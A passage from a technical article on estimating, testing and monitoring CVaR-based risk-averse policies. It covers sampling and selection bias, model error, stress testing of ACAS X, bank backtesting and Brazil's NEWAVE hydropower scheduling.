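Fitting a curve also leads to underestimating risk if one treats the fitted parameters as exact. Pitera and Schmidt (2020), in *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails*, show that this happens even when returns are normally distributed. With 20 observations, the usual calculation puts the 1% quantile 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Allowing for errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation moves it to about 2.60. They found that the underestimate gets worse with heavier tails, smaller samples, more extreme risk levels and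 changing volatility.

### Choosing the best score

The discussion so far assumes that the policy was fixed before the test. If a designer instead tests several policies and keeps the one with the best score, that score is also likely to be too high, because the policy may have scored best just by luck.

Suppose one safe policy always returns 90, and five risky ones each have the 1-in-1,000 disaster. The designer tests each for 500 runs. The chance that at least one risky policy shows no disaster is 1 − 0.39⁵, or about 99%. In that case, the designer chooses a risky policy because its estimated CVaR is 100, compared with 90 for the safe policy, but its true CVaR is −910.

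*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to explain this effect, called the optimiser's curse. The average of the best score is at least as high as the best average score, which is also why picking the best target $z$ biases the CVaR estimate upwards. More data shrinks the error but doesn't eliminate it. According to *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the probability that the chosen option turns out worse than its score does not vanish as the sample grows.

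Training also selects among policies, and it compares far more than six. A program that improves a policy on a fixed set of sampled runs will favour actions whose disasters happen to be missing from that set. Scoring the final policy on fresh runs removes this selection bias, but another 500 runs would still not include the disaster 61% of the time.

Random variation in the training data also adds a risk that doesn't depend on misleading scores. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) considers a company that retrains and redeploys a policy many times, and calculates CVaR over the combined results of all deployments. Suppose α = 0.1 and there are two options. One always returns −10. The other returns −100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Each has a CVaR of −10, so neither choice is a mistake by this measure. But if the training data lead the company to each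 option half the time, the worst tenth of all results consists of the 0.5% at −100 and another 9.5% at −10, and the CVaR is −14.5.

The extra 4.5 is what Besbes and Rieger call the sample-risk premium. It would be zero for a company that cared only about the mean. In their numerical examples, where the decision-maker chooses the action that would have done best on the sample, the premium made up about 74% to 97% of the total shortfall relative to someone who knew the true distribution. The usual assessment leaves the premium out because it evaluates only the action that one sample produced. That is appropriate for someone who deploys a single policy once, but not for a company that keeps retraining.

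### Errors in the model

A planner with a model can simulate as many runs as needed, so sampling error is less of a problem, but the model comes from limited data or guesses. The imagined opponent in the reweighting form of CVaR offers some protection against errors in the model, but only if the model gives the disaster a nonzero probability.

If one of the 500 observed runs used to build a model was a disaster, the estimated probability of disaster is 0.002, and at α = 0.01 the opponent can raise it to 0.2. If none was, the estimate is zero and the opponent can't change it. Lowering α, the natural way to ask for more caution, doesn't help in that case, because the model gives a CVaR of 100 at every α. The robustness claim holds only if the model gives each disastrous run at least α times its true probability. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and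 colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that CVaR guards against reweightings of the estimated distribution, which may not include the true distribution.

CVaR also magnifies the errors that remain. Pariente and Indelman use the fact that if the model's probability of falling below any threshold is wrong by at most $\eta$, the CVaR can be wrong by up to

$$\frac{R\,\eta}{\alpha}.$$

In the missed-disaster example, raising the true probability of disaster from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the mean from 89.9 to 79.8. The CVaR at α = 0.01 falls from −910 to −1,920, a change 100 times as large. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation* gives confidence bounds for cases like this, where the samples come from the wrong distribution, provided there is a known limit on how much it differs from the true one. More simulated runs reduce the sampling error, but not the part of the bound that allows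 for the wrong distribution.

Model errors and selection bias reinforce each other in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed set of past data and can't test new actions. Rigter describes how a policy trained in a model built from such data learns to exploit the parts of the model that the data don't cover. The model is least accurate there, and training favors actions whose results the model overestimates.

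### Chance and ignorance

Rigter distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains even with perfect knowledge of the environment, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the environment and can be reduced with more data.

Suppose each crossing of a road causes a crash with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so the risk comes from chance. Now suppose instead that the road either never causes a crash or always does, and the planner gives the bad case a probability of 0.1, so the risk comes from ignorance. A single crossing has the same distribution of outcomes in both cases, and therefore the same CVaR. But if a company sends 100 cars at once, it should expect about ten crashes in the first case, while in the second there is a 10% probability that all 100 will crash. Sending one car first would show whether the road is safe in the second case, but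 one crossing reveals little when crashes are random.

Even with a perfect model, a robot can be uncertain about its current state, for example when a corner blocks its sensors. Pariente and Indelman designed their planner for this kind of uncertainty.

### A driving experiment

Löhr and colleagues tested what happens when an agent acts as if it knows something it doesn't. A simulated car has to reach a goal on a small grid. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each of which causes a crash with probability 0.1, so about 27% of drives crash. A detour of 26 steps is safe. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The direct route has a mean return of 20.4, and the detour always returns 14. At α = 0.1 the detour is clearly better, because more than a tenth of drives on the direct route crash.

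The agents don't know the crash probabilities and plan from fixed data. The data contain 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell, none with a crash, but only $k$ observations of each hazard cell. The experiment compared three agents:

- one that maximises the mean return, using the observed crash rates as if they were exact
- one that maximises CVaR, using the same observed rates
- one that maximises CVaR under the worst crash probabilities in a credal set, meaning a set of plausible models.

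The credal set contains every crash probability whose likelihood is at least 15% of the maximum. If a cell has had no crashes in $k$ observations, the highest crash probability in the set is $1 - 0.15^{1/k}$. This is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The CVaR agents plan with the threshold method, so the result doesn't depend on the faulty dual decomposition.

The agent that used CVaR with observed rates drove into the hazard when $k$ was small. Its data had no recorded crashes, so its estimated crash rate was zero and its model contained no tail to avoid. The credal agent took the detour at every $k$ and never crashed. The experiment used 150 random datasets for each $k$ and drove each planned route 1,000 times.

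Selection bias also affected the agent that maximised the mean. It avoided hazard cells with a recorded crash in favour of hazard cells where, by chance, none had been recorded, and this sometimes took it through a fourth hazard cell. Its mean return was 19.1, less than the 20.4 it could have had by driving straight.

On a larger map, where the crash probability was only 0.012 per hazard cell, the CVaR agent with observed rates needed more data to become safe. The direct route crossed twelve such cells, and about 13% of drives along it ended in a crash. The agent still took this route with 67 observations per cell, and with 90 it did so in 73% of the datasets. It was safe only with at least 167 observations per cell. The credal agent again never crashed.

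The credal agent does better in the experiment because the hazard really is dangerous. If it had been harmless, the direct route would have returned 32 every time. After twenty crash-free observations per cell, the credal agent would still have allowed for a crash probability of 9% and taken the detour, which returns 18 less per drive. Planning for the worst also doesn't always favour the safer route. Even in ordinary cells, the highest plausible crash probability is 0.19%, which adds up to 4.6% over the detour. Löhr and colleagues note that the agent prefers the detour only if the data cover these cells well enough. With fewer observations, it can rate a long, safe route below a short, dangerous one.

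### Worst cases, averages and the price of caution

Rigter explains that robust planning, which prepares for the worst of several plausible models, guards against uncertainty about the model but is neutral towards the randomness within it. It suits a policy that will run many times, so that good and bad luck average out. The credal agent combines robust planning with CVaR to guard against both model uncertainty and bad luck. Distributionally robust methods also prepare for the worst case in a set, but the set contains distributions close to an estimated one. Some of these sets contain only reweightings of outcomes already in the data, so, like CVaR estimated from the same data, they miss outcomes that the data lacks.

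A Bayesian planner assigns each possible model a probability and updates it as data arrive. Rigter proposes maximising the CVaR of the return over both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it, so that a single risk level covers both. The policy can also adapt as the agent learns which model is true.

The missed-disaster example shows how much the approaches can differ. After 500 clean runs, a planner that knows the only bad outcome is −10,000 could calculate the CVaR at α = 0.01 in several ways:

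| Approach | Probability of disaster | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | 100 |
| Bayesian average, all probabilities equally likely at first | 0.002 | −1,912 |
| Worst case at 95% confidence | 0.006 | −5,933 |
| Truth | 0.001 | −910 |

The cautious answers are too low here, and a planner that used them would reject this policy in favour of a worse one that always returned −1,500. The Bayesian answer also depends on the planner's initial beliefs. If these had been equivalent to seeing one disaster in 1,000 earlier runs, the CVaR would be about −573, which is too high. The worst-case approach needs no initial beliefs, but someone still has to choose the confidence level.

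How much caution worsens the average result depends on the task. On the small driving map, the detour lowers the mean return by about 31%, but on the larger one by only about 3%. In a simulated hospital test by Löhr and colleagues, the program had to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis had a cost of 20, by far the worst outcome, and the training data contained few patients from one group with unusual sepsis symptoms. Compared with a program that minimised the mean cost, the credal method cut the CVaR of the cost from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the CVaR rule to point estimates also reduced the tail cost, but with about three times the mean cost, because the program sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

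The hospital test also varied how many of the unusual sepsis cases were in the training data. A method that trained the network directly for CVaR avoided the worst errors if the data included some of these cases, but without any it did as badly as the program that minimised the mean. The credal method's CVaR stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 throughout. Its advantage over the other methods mostly disappeared once the data contained 30 such cases, so the extra caution helps most when evidence is scarce.

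All of these methods require someone to specify what could go wrong. The driving agent's model included the possibility that a cell could cause a crash, and the hospital program's list of conditions included sepsis. If a Bayesian prior gives an event zero probability, new data cannot raise that probability, and a set of plausible models does not protect against an event that none of them includes.

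### Conditions that change

All the calculations above assume that the data come from the conditions in which the policy will run. If conditions change after deployment, more data from the old conditions reduces the planner's estimated uncertainty without making its estimates more accurate.

Some changes are visible in the program's inputs. For image classifiers, the credal method by Löhr and colleagues widens its set of plausible probabilities when a new image resembles few training images. They tested the method on increasingly corrupted medical images, and its CVaR was as good as or better than that of other risk-averse methods. Its lead grew with the corruption when the loss was unbounded, but grew much less when the loss was bounded.

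Other changes do not appear in the agent's inputs. The driving agent identifies a cell only by its position, and its 1,000 crash-free observations of each cell on the detour limit the plausible crash probability there to 0.19%. If the road later ices over, that limit stays the same until someone discards the old observations or the car starts to record crashes.

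## How a risk-averse policy is tested

A sign error that takes minutes to find in a problem with two decisions can take weeks to find in a driving simulator, so a team should start with the checks that take the least effort. From least to most effort, these are writing down the objective, running the code on tiny problems, simulating the finished policy, and comparing it with other policies. More elaborate methods are worthwhile only once a policy has passed all four.

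### Writing down the objective

The team should first write out the full objective without looking at the code. They should specify whether the numbers are rewards or costs, which tail is the bad one, and whether α is the share of outcomes included or left out. They should also specify whether the risk measure applies once to the whole run or again at each step, and how much weight to give later rewards.

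Even specialists are inconsistent about these details. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses α for the share of returns left out in its theory, so that CVaR at level 0 is the mean, but for the share included in its experiments. Muni and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the VaR, which fails for discrete returns. Their algorithm is unaffected because it uses the maximisation over a target, but test code written from that definition would score policies wrongly.

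Discounting, which is easy to overlook, makes late accidents count less than early ones. Muni and colleagues, for example, discount the number of craters their robot enters. With γ = 0.95, an accident 50 steps into a run counts for 8% as much as an immediate one. That may be reasonable for financial losses, but it rarely is for injuries. A team that discounts in training because the mathematics requires it should probably also test undiscounted totals.

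A written objective brings disagreements about the policy's purpose into the open. It doesn't show whether the code matches it.

### Problems with known answers

In a very small problem, a program can list every policy, calculate the CVaR of each, and keep the best. It must include policies that react to earlier results, but it can skip those that randomise, because they never have a higher CVaR than the best deterministic policy. The two-gamble game of Zhou and colleagues has 6 such policies. A third gamble raises the number to 42, a fourth to 1,806, and a fifth to more than three million. Tiny problems are still enough to expose many errors, and a wrong answer often shows what caused it.

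| Test problem | α | Correct CVaR | Wrong answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.1 | −150 | 75 | Averages every return at or below the VaR |
| Route A | 0.1 | −150 | −400 | Leaves out returns equal to the VaR |
| Route A | 0.1 | −150 | 72 | Treats α as the share left out |
| Route A | 0.1 | −150 | 100 | Averages the best tenth |
| Two gambles | 0.1 | 79 | −10 | Applies CVaR afresh at each step |
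| Two gambles | 0.15 | 84.3 | 82.7 | Policy can't react to the first result |
| Lim and Malik's first problem | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | Applies CVaR afresh at each step |

The dual decomposition would pass every row of this table, so the team also needs a counterexample from Hau and colleagues. The test should compare the reported CVaR, the CVaR of the returned policy and the best possible CVaR. In their example with three options, the reported CVaR is 100, the returned policy's is 0 and the best possible is 50. Published counterexamples cover only known mistakes, so the team can look for others by generating thousands of small random problems and comparing the program's answers with those found by enumeration. Whole-number rewards are best because they often produce the ties and repeated returns that expose errors.

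A known answer also lets researchers measure how reliably a program learns. Wang and colleagues trained their program 30 times on a storage problem whose lowest possible CVaR of cost, under their long-run objective, was 18.41. They counted a run as successful if its policy came within 1% of that value. With a warm-up length of 2,000, 29 runs succeeded and the other had a CVaR of 19.115, about 4% too high. With each of two longer warm-ups, all 30 runs succeeded. Even 30 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 11%, according to the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion.

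Wang and colleagues also scored policies that were still trying out other actions. These had a worse CVaR than the final versions, which always took the best-rated action, so a team should test the exact version it will release.

Testing a policy on tiny problems reveals errors in the equations and the code. It gives little evidence about how a neural network will behave in a large problem, and none about whether the simulator is realistic.

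### Fresh runs of the frozen policy

Next, the team stops all learning and exploration, simulates new runs, and compares their CVaR with the CVaR the program reported. Separate code should calculate the test result from the raw rewards, since a sign error in a shared function would affect both numbers equally. If the policy tracks a threshold or a risk level, it must start each run from the correct value.

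The number of runs needed depends on the size of the error the team wants to detect. With $z$ for the VaR, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n}}\;\mathrm{sd}\big[(z-X)_+\big].$$

In the version of Hau's example where the hard state has a probability of 0.01, the dual decomposition gives a CVaR of 150 at α = 0.02, but its policy has an actual CVaR of 100. If that policy takes the safe option, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is about 70 with 200 runs and 10 with 10,000. The gap of 50 could easily be missed with 200 runs but would be obvious with 10,000.

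Adding runs shrinks sampling error but not an evaluation gap. The direction of a persistent difference helps to identify its cause. Godbout and Durand proved that the dual decomposition never underestimates the true CVaR. Muni's planner never overestimates it if it rounds cautiously, so if a policy from that planner does clearly worse than reported, the code has a bug.

A policy can pass this check and still be far from the best. For example, the shortcut from distributional reinforcement learning may report its policy's CVaR accurately, as may a policy gradient that has stopped learning. The check also misses errors in the simulator if the reported and realised figures both depend on that simulator.

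### Other policies and other risk levels

A policy can perform poorly even when its risk is reported accurately, so the team needs to compare it with other policies. The obvious ones are a policy trained to maximise the mean and one that does nothing. The plain CVaR gradient failed this comparison in Greenberg's driving game. Running all the policies on the same random seeds makes differences easier to see, because every policy faces the same random conditions.

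The team should also train policies at several risk levels and score every policy at every level. If the policy trained for α = 0.3 has a better CVaR at α = 0.1 than the one trained for 0.1, training at 0.1 has failed. The best achievable CVaR can't fall as α rises, and at α = 1 the program should match the risk-neutral policy.

It makes sense to test more risk levels around a switch in behaviour, such as the robot's change of route in Muni's crater test. That test went down to α = 0.01, where the tail contained only 100 of the 10,000 runs, so its estimates are least precise there.

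A sweep can't reveal an option that none of its policies takes. If every policy comes from the dual decomposition, the sweep would miss the small gamble in Hau's example. An upper bound from the threshold method would show that a better policy might exist.

### Estimating risk from another policy's records

Sometimes a team cannot safely run the new policy, for instance because it would treat real patients. The team may have only records from another policy, such as the doctors' own decisions. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to estimate the new policy's risk from such records when each case involves a single decision. The 2022 paper extends the method to runs with many steps.

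The method gives each recorded run a weight and uses the weights to estimate the new policy's distribution of returns:

$$\hat F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}_{\{X_i\le t\}},\qquad w_i=\prod_h\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\beta(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

Here π is the new policy and β the old one, so a run gets more weight if the new policy was more likely than the old one to act that way. Suppose the delivery company has records of 1,000 deliveries, with route A chosen at random for 200 of them, and wants to assess a policy that always takes A. Each of those 200 runs gets a weight of 5, and the rest get 0. If ten of the 200 were disasters, the estimated probability of disaster is 10 × 5/1,000 = 0.05. The company can calculate the mean and the CVaR at every α from the same estimated distribution.

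Long runs are a problem because a run's weight is the product of its weights at each step. Suppose the new policy is deterministic and the old one chooses the same action with 95% probability at each step. Over 200 steps, only about one run in 28,500 matches the new policy throughout, and all the others get a weight of zero. A million recorded runs then provide about as much information as 35 runs of the new policy.

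To reduce this problem, Huang and colleagues combine the weights with a model of the environment. At each step, their doubly robust estimator starts from the distribution the model predicts, $\bar F$, and corrects it using the records:

$$\hat F_{s}(t)=\bar F_{s}(t)+w\Big(\hat F_{s'}\Big(\frac{t-r}{\gamma}\Big)-\bar F_{s,a}(t)\Big).$$

A good model keeps the corrections small, so large weights distort the estimate less. It reduces the noise caused by differences between the two policies' actions but can't remove the randomness of the environment. Even if the model is poor, the estimated distribution is still right on average, although the CVaR calculated from it can be biased.

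Huang and colleagues tested doubly robust estimates on a grid world with a cliff and on a simulator of diabetes treatment, each with runs of 200 steps. The old policy mixed the new policy's actions with random ones. In both tests, the doubly robust estimates had smaller errors than weighting alone. With very few records, the model alone could do better, but it estimated the dangerous high tail of costs poorly.

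Evaluators can estimate the fraction of runs at or below a value by counting those runs directly, which is more accurate in the low tail, or by subtracting the fraction above it from one, which is more accurate in the high tail. A cautious team cares most about low rewards or high costs, so counting from below suits rewards and counting from above suits costs. In one sentence, Huang and colleagues recommend counting from above for rewards, but their variance formulas imply the opposite. Their experiments used costs, and counting from above worked much better for CVaR, as the formulas predict.

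The evidence for this weighting method comes from simulators, where the old policy's probabilities are known exactly. Doctors, however, don't record the probability of each decision, and they may react to signs that never enter the records. Weighting also can't estimate the outcome of an action that the old policy never took.

### Making rare failures common

If the team has a simulator, it can keep the policy and change the environment instead. It draws disturbances such as gusts or sensor faults from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, and then corrects for the change. With $p$ for the real distribution and $x_i$ for the disturbances in run $i$, importance sampling estimates the probability of failure as

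$$\hat P(\text{failure})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}_{\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

To estimate CVaR, the team applies the same weights to the shortfalls below a target. The policy in the earlier example returns 100 except for a 1-in-1,000 disaster at −10,000. If the simulator raises the probability of disaster to 0.5, each disaster gets a weight of 0.002. With 500 such runs and the target fixed at 100, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.01 has a standard error of about 45. Ordinary simulation would need about half a million runs for the same precision.

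However, $q$ can make some other failure rarer. Suppose a second fault also causes a disaster in one run out of 1,000, but $q$ makes it ten times less common. There is then a 95% chance that it appears in none of the 500 runs. In that case, the estimate will be close to −910 with a small apparent error, although the true CVaR is −1,920.

The team therefore has to look for unknown ways the policy can fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) train a second program to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. At each step, the program's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to how far the system was from failing. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward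 is the most likely one.

The bonus for reaching a failure has to be large enough that an unlikely failure scores higher than a likely harmless path. Suppose a path to failure has a log-probability of −40, while a harmless path has a log-probability of −5 and loses 10 points for missing failure by 10 units. The failure scores higher only if the bonus exceeds 25.

The method doesn't need access to the simulator's internals. The program can choose the seeds of its random-number generator and replay them to return to an earlier point. Lee and colleagues, who were part of the validation team for ACAS X, used the method to test prototypes of the system, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. They ran 2,000 search iterations on each of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, looking for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other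 horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

In 18 of the encounters, the search found one. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. Others involved unusually fast turns, or pilots who first manoeuvred against the instruction. The team reported its results to the developers of ACAS X, so the method has a documented use in engineering as well as in research.

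The search was looking for collisions, so the 18% does not measure how often they would normally occur. In the other 82 encounters, a collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed one. The method also treats all failures as equally bad, so it finds likely failures, while CVaR depends on both likelihood and severity.

An extension of adaptive stress testing runs two systems on the same random seeds and looks for cases where only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. The same method could find situations where a risk-averse policy crashes and a risk-neutral one does not.

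### Statistical verification

To show that failures are rare enough, which a search for failures can't do, the team can fix a requirement and a confidence level in advance, simulate independent runs, and calculate which failure rates the result rules out. If $n$ runs contain no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the requirement is on CVaR, the team can use the confidence bounds discussed earlier instead.

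Repeating the test until it succeeds invalidates the guarantee. If the true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, a batch of 30,000 runs has a 5% chance of containing no failures. A team that kept testing the same policy would have a more than 50% chance of getting a batch with no failures within 14 attempts.

Large simulations of this kind were part of the evaluation of ACAS X, whose rules engineers computed by dynamic programming in a model of aircraft encounters. The controller was therefore not a neural network trained by trial and error, but the statistics work the same way. Lee and colleagues reproduce results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the probability of a near mid-air collision:

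| Set of encounters | Number | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |

If every encounter in the first set counts equally, ACAS X had about 1,040 near collisions in that set, so the standard error is about 3% of the estimated risk. In the third set, the estimated risk is more than 100 times as high. The choice of encounters therefore affects the estimate far more than sampling error does, and adding runs would not correct a poor choice.

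Formal verification can prove that a property holds in every state of a model, without sampling. Lee and colleagues note that it is difficult to apply to large systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model or check only part of it. The proof then applies to the simplified version.

### How banks check their forecasts

Banks see only one outcome for each daily forecast of trading risk, so they test their forecasts by comparing them with outcomes over a long period, which is called backtesting. A deployed policy may also produce only one outcome under each set of conditions, because conditions can change between runs.

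The simplest backtest counts the days when the loss was worse than the forecast VaR. At α = 0.01, a correct model should have about 2.5 such days in 250. The Basel Committee puts a model in the green zone if it has up to four, the yellow zone if it has five to nine, and the red zone if it has ten or more. Although the committee now sets capital by expected shortfall, its rules still call for backtests that count VaR breaches, which don't show how large the losses beyond the VaR were.

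Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely proposed tests that include the size of those losses in 2014. One of them, Test 2, uses the statistic

$$Z = 1-\frac{1}{N\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{x_t\,\mathbf{1}_{\{x_t\le v_t\}}}{c_t},$$

where $x_t$ is the day's return, and $v_t$ and $c_t$ are the forecast VaR and CVaR. If the forecasts are right, $Z$ averages zero. It becomes negative if breaches are too frequent or too severe. With α = 0.025, 250 days and a CVaR forecast of −100 every day, six breaches averaging −105 give a value of about −0.01. Ten breaches averaging −120 give −0.92, more than two standard deviations below zero if returns are normally distributed.

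*Unbiased estimation of risk* (2016) used Test 2 to compare two estimators of expected shortfall on subsets of 50 observations. The test statistic was closer to zero for the bias-corrected estimator than for the standard one in 95.4% of cases. But Test 2 would be awkward for many learned policies because it divides by the forecast CVaR, which makes no sense when the CVaR is zero or positive, as it is for route B.

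*Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) fits a line that relates the expected shortfall (CVaR) of the outcomes to the forecasts. If the forecasts are right, the line has an intercept of zero and a slope of one. An intercept of −50 with a slope of one would mean that every CVaR forecast for rewards is 50 too high. One version of the test needs only CVaR forecasts, which would suit a program that doesn't report VaR. But the forecasts must vary, so the test can't estimate a slope for a policy that reports the same CVaR before every run.

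### Why CVaR needs VaR as a partner

A test can check whether one set of forecasts is right, but comparing two forecasters requires a scoring function, which gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Squared error works for the mean because the true mean is the forecast with the lowest average penalty. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring function gives its true value the lowest average penalty in the same way. VaR is elicitable when the quantile is unique, but CVaR is not.

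A small example shows why no scoring function works for CVaR. Take α = 0.5 and two lotteries. One always pays 0. The other pays −100 with probability 0.25 and 100 otherwise, so its worst half also averages 0. If a scoring function worked for CVaR, a forecast of 0 would have the lowest average penalty for both lotteries. It would then also have the lowest for a coin toss between them, because the coin toss's average penalty is the mean of the other two. But the coin toss pays −100 in an eighth of cases and its worst half averages −25, so the correct forecast is −25, not 0.

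Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved that the difficulty disappears if the forecaster gives VaR and CVaR together. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of suitable scoring functions. One of them, for forecasts $v$ and $c$, is

$$S=\big(\mathbf{1}_{\{x\le v\}}-\alpha\big)(v-x)+e^{c}\Big(c-\Big[v-\frac{1}{\alpha}(v-x)_+\Big]-1\Big).$$

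The first part penalises the VaR forecast alone. The square brackets contain the same expression as the maximisation form of CVaR. For any $v$, the best $c$ is the average of that expression, and the penalty is lowest when this average is highest, which happens when $v$ is the VaR and $c$ is the CVaR.

The units used for returns affect how well the score works. For route A, $c$ is −150, and $e^{-150}$ is so small that the CVaR forecast has almost no effect on the score. Measuring returns in hundreds fixes this. Different functions in the family can also rank imperfect forecasts differently, and Fissler and colleagues leave open which one regulators should use.

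A simulation shows the value of comparing forecasters. Daily returns are normally distributed around a mean that changes each day. One forecaster knows the day's mean, while the other knows only the long-run distribution. Both are right given what they know, but the first is much more useful. With 250 days per test and 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary expected-shortfall backtest put the informed forecaster in the green zone 94% of the time, and the comparative test did so 87% of the time. When the bank was the uninformed forecaster, its model passed the ordinary tests even though a better one was available.

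The reported CVaR of a car's driving policy could likewise be right over the whole year but too high on icy days and too low on dry ones. An ordinary backtest over the year might miss this, but a comparison with forecasts that use the weather would detect it.

Fissler and colleagues also suggest reversing the burden of proof. A bank would have to show that its model is better than a standard one, just as a drug maker may have to show that a new drug is better than an existing treatment. Regulators already require banks to count VaR breaches, but this comparison is still a proposal.

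### Monitoring after release

The tests of learning programs by Muni, Wang and Huang and their colleagues all took place in simulated or small model problems. Banks offer a better guide to monitoring, and Brazil's electricity planners also backtest the model that schedules power stations. For a learned policy, the team would record the forecast VaR and CVaR before each run and the return afterwards. It could then calculate

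$$D = v-\frac{1}{\alpha}(v-x)_+-c .$$

If both forecasts are right, $D$ averages zero. A negative average suggests the reported CVaR is too high. An error in the VaR forecast can only lower the average, so it may cause a false alarm but can't hide an overstated CVaR. Unlike Acerbi and Székely's ratio, $D$ works when the CVaR is positive.

Returns alone may reveal an increase in risk too late. If the probability of a disaster rises from one in 1,000 runs to one in 100, the first disaster still takes about 100 runs on average. Near misses are more frequent, and a team that has used adaptive stress testing already has a measure of how close each run came to failure. The team should compare recent runs with the forecasts separately from older runs, because years of results from dry roads can hide poor results from one icy week.

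Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A correct forecast given a fresh test at the 5% level every month has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. The team therefore needs to choose a threshold that accounts for the whole monitoring period, and decide beforehand what happens when the policy crosses it. Fissler and colleagues point out that a bank's standard fallback method might fail the same test as the bank's own model, or even be worse. A robot's backup controller needs testing for the same reason.

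Finally, the team should record the probability of every action the policy takes. These records can later help the team assess a new version without running it. But if the released policy never randomises, any run in which the new version would have acted differently gets a weight of zero.

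## A deployed case: Brazil's power dispatch

Most of the policies discussed so far have run only in simulators, but Brazil uses CVaR-based scheduling on its national grid, and the results also set electricity prices. All amounts in this section are costs, so the worst outcomes are the highest, and CVaR is the average of the highest α share of costs.

Brazil relies heavily on hydropower. Water released today costs nothing, but it won't be available in a drought, when the operator has to burn expensive fuel or cut supply. Burning fuel today saves water, but the money spent on fuel is wasted if heavy rain then makes the reservoirs overflow.

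NEWAVE, a program from the research centre Cepel, weighs these two risks month by month. According to CCEE, which runs the electricity market, NEWAVE estimates the future cost of energy and passes it to a short-term program, DECOMP. A third program, DESSEM, then calculates each day's schedule and the settlement price.

### Estimating the future cost of water

An ordinary dynamic program would need a table of every combination of reservoir levels. With 12 reservoirs at ten levels each, that is a trillion entries. NEWAVE instead uses stochastic dual dynamic programming, which *Modelling power markets with multi-stage stochastic Nash equilibria* (2019) traces to a paper by Pereira and colleagues and describes as heavily used in industry. It estimates future costs only around the reservoir levels that simulations reach:

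1. Start with a rough estimate of the future cost for each amount of stored water.
2. Simulate many sequences of river inflows. In each month, choose the schedule with the lowest sum of fuel cost now and estimated future cost, and record the reservoir levels.
3. Work backwards from the last month. At each recorded level, solve the next month's problem for 20 possible inflows, and note the cost of each and how much one more unit of water would reduce it.
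4. Combine the 20 results into one straight line and add it to the estimate for the month before.
5. Repeat with the improved estimate.

Suppose the combined future cost at a storage level of 50 is 1,000, and each extra unit of water would save 8. The costs and constraints are linear, so the future cost is a convex function of storage and never drops below its tangent line at 50, which means it is at least 1,000 − 8($v$ − 50) at any level $v$. The program's estimate at each level is the highest value among the lines it has found so far.

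This resembles reinforcement learning because the program simulates its current policy, updates its estimate of future cost and derives a new policy from that estimate. But engineers supply the model of plants and inflows, so the program doesn't learn by trial and error on the real system. It also makes each month's decision by solving a linear program instead of trying out actions.

The lines also guarantee that, for the inflows in the model, the estimated cost is never above the best achievable cost. A neural network usually offers no such guarantee. But an unfinished run makes the future look cheaper than it is, which is the wrong direction of error for a cautious planner.

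A planner who minimises the mean cost can check the estimate by simulating the policy and averaging its total costs. This doesn't work for a nested objective, which is neither the mean nor the CVaR of those totals. Guigues, Shapiro and Cheng (2021), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimal Control*, call the lack of an upper bound a long-standing problem. They propose a statistical upper bound and apply it to a real hydrothermal planning problem.

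NEWAVE's stopping rule uses only the lower bound. The program stops once the bound has changed by less than 0.1% in six consecutive rounds, with a minimum of 30 rounds and a maximum of 50, according to *NEWAVE Híbrido e Calibração do CVaR* (2024) by CPAMP, the government commission that evaluated the model.

### What the pair (15, 40) means

Official documents write the objective as

$$(1-\lambda)\,E[C] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[C],$$

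where $C$ is the total operating cost. The current setting is α = 15% and λ = 40%, or (15, 40) for short. Read literally, the formula describes static risk, but NEWAVE applies it in every month:

$$F_t(v) = (1-\lambda)\,E\big[Q_t(v,\xi)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[Q_t(v,\xi)\big].$$

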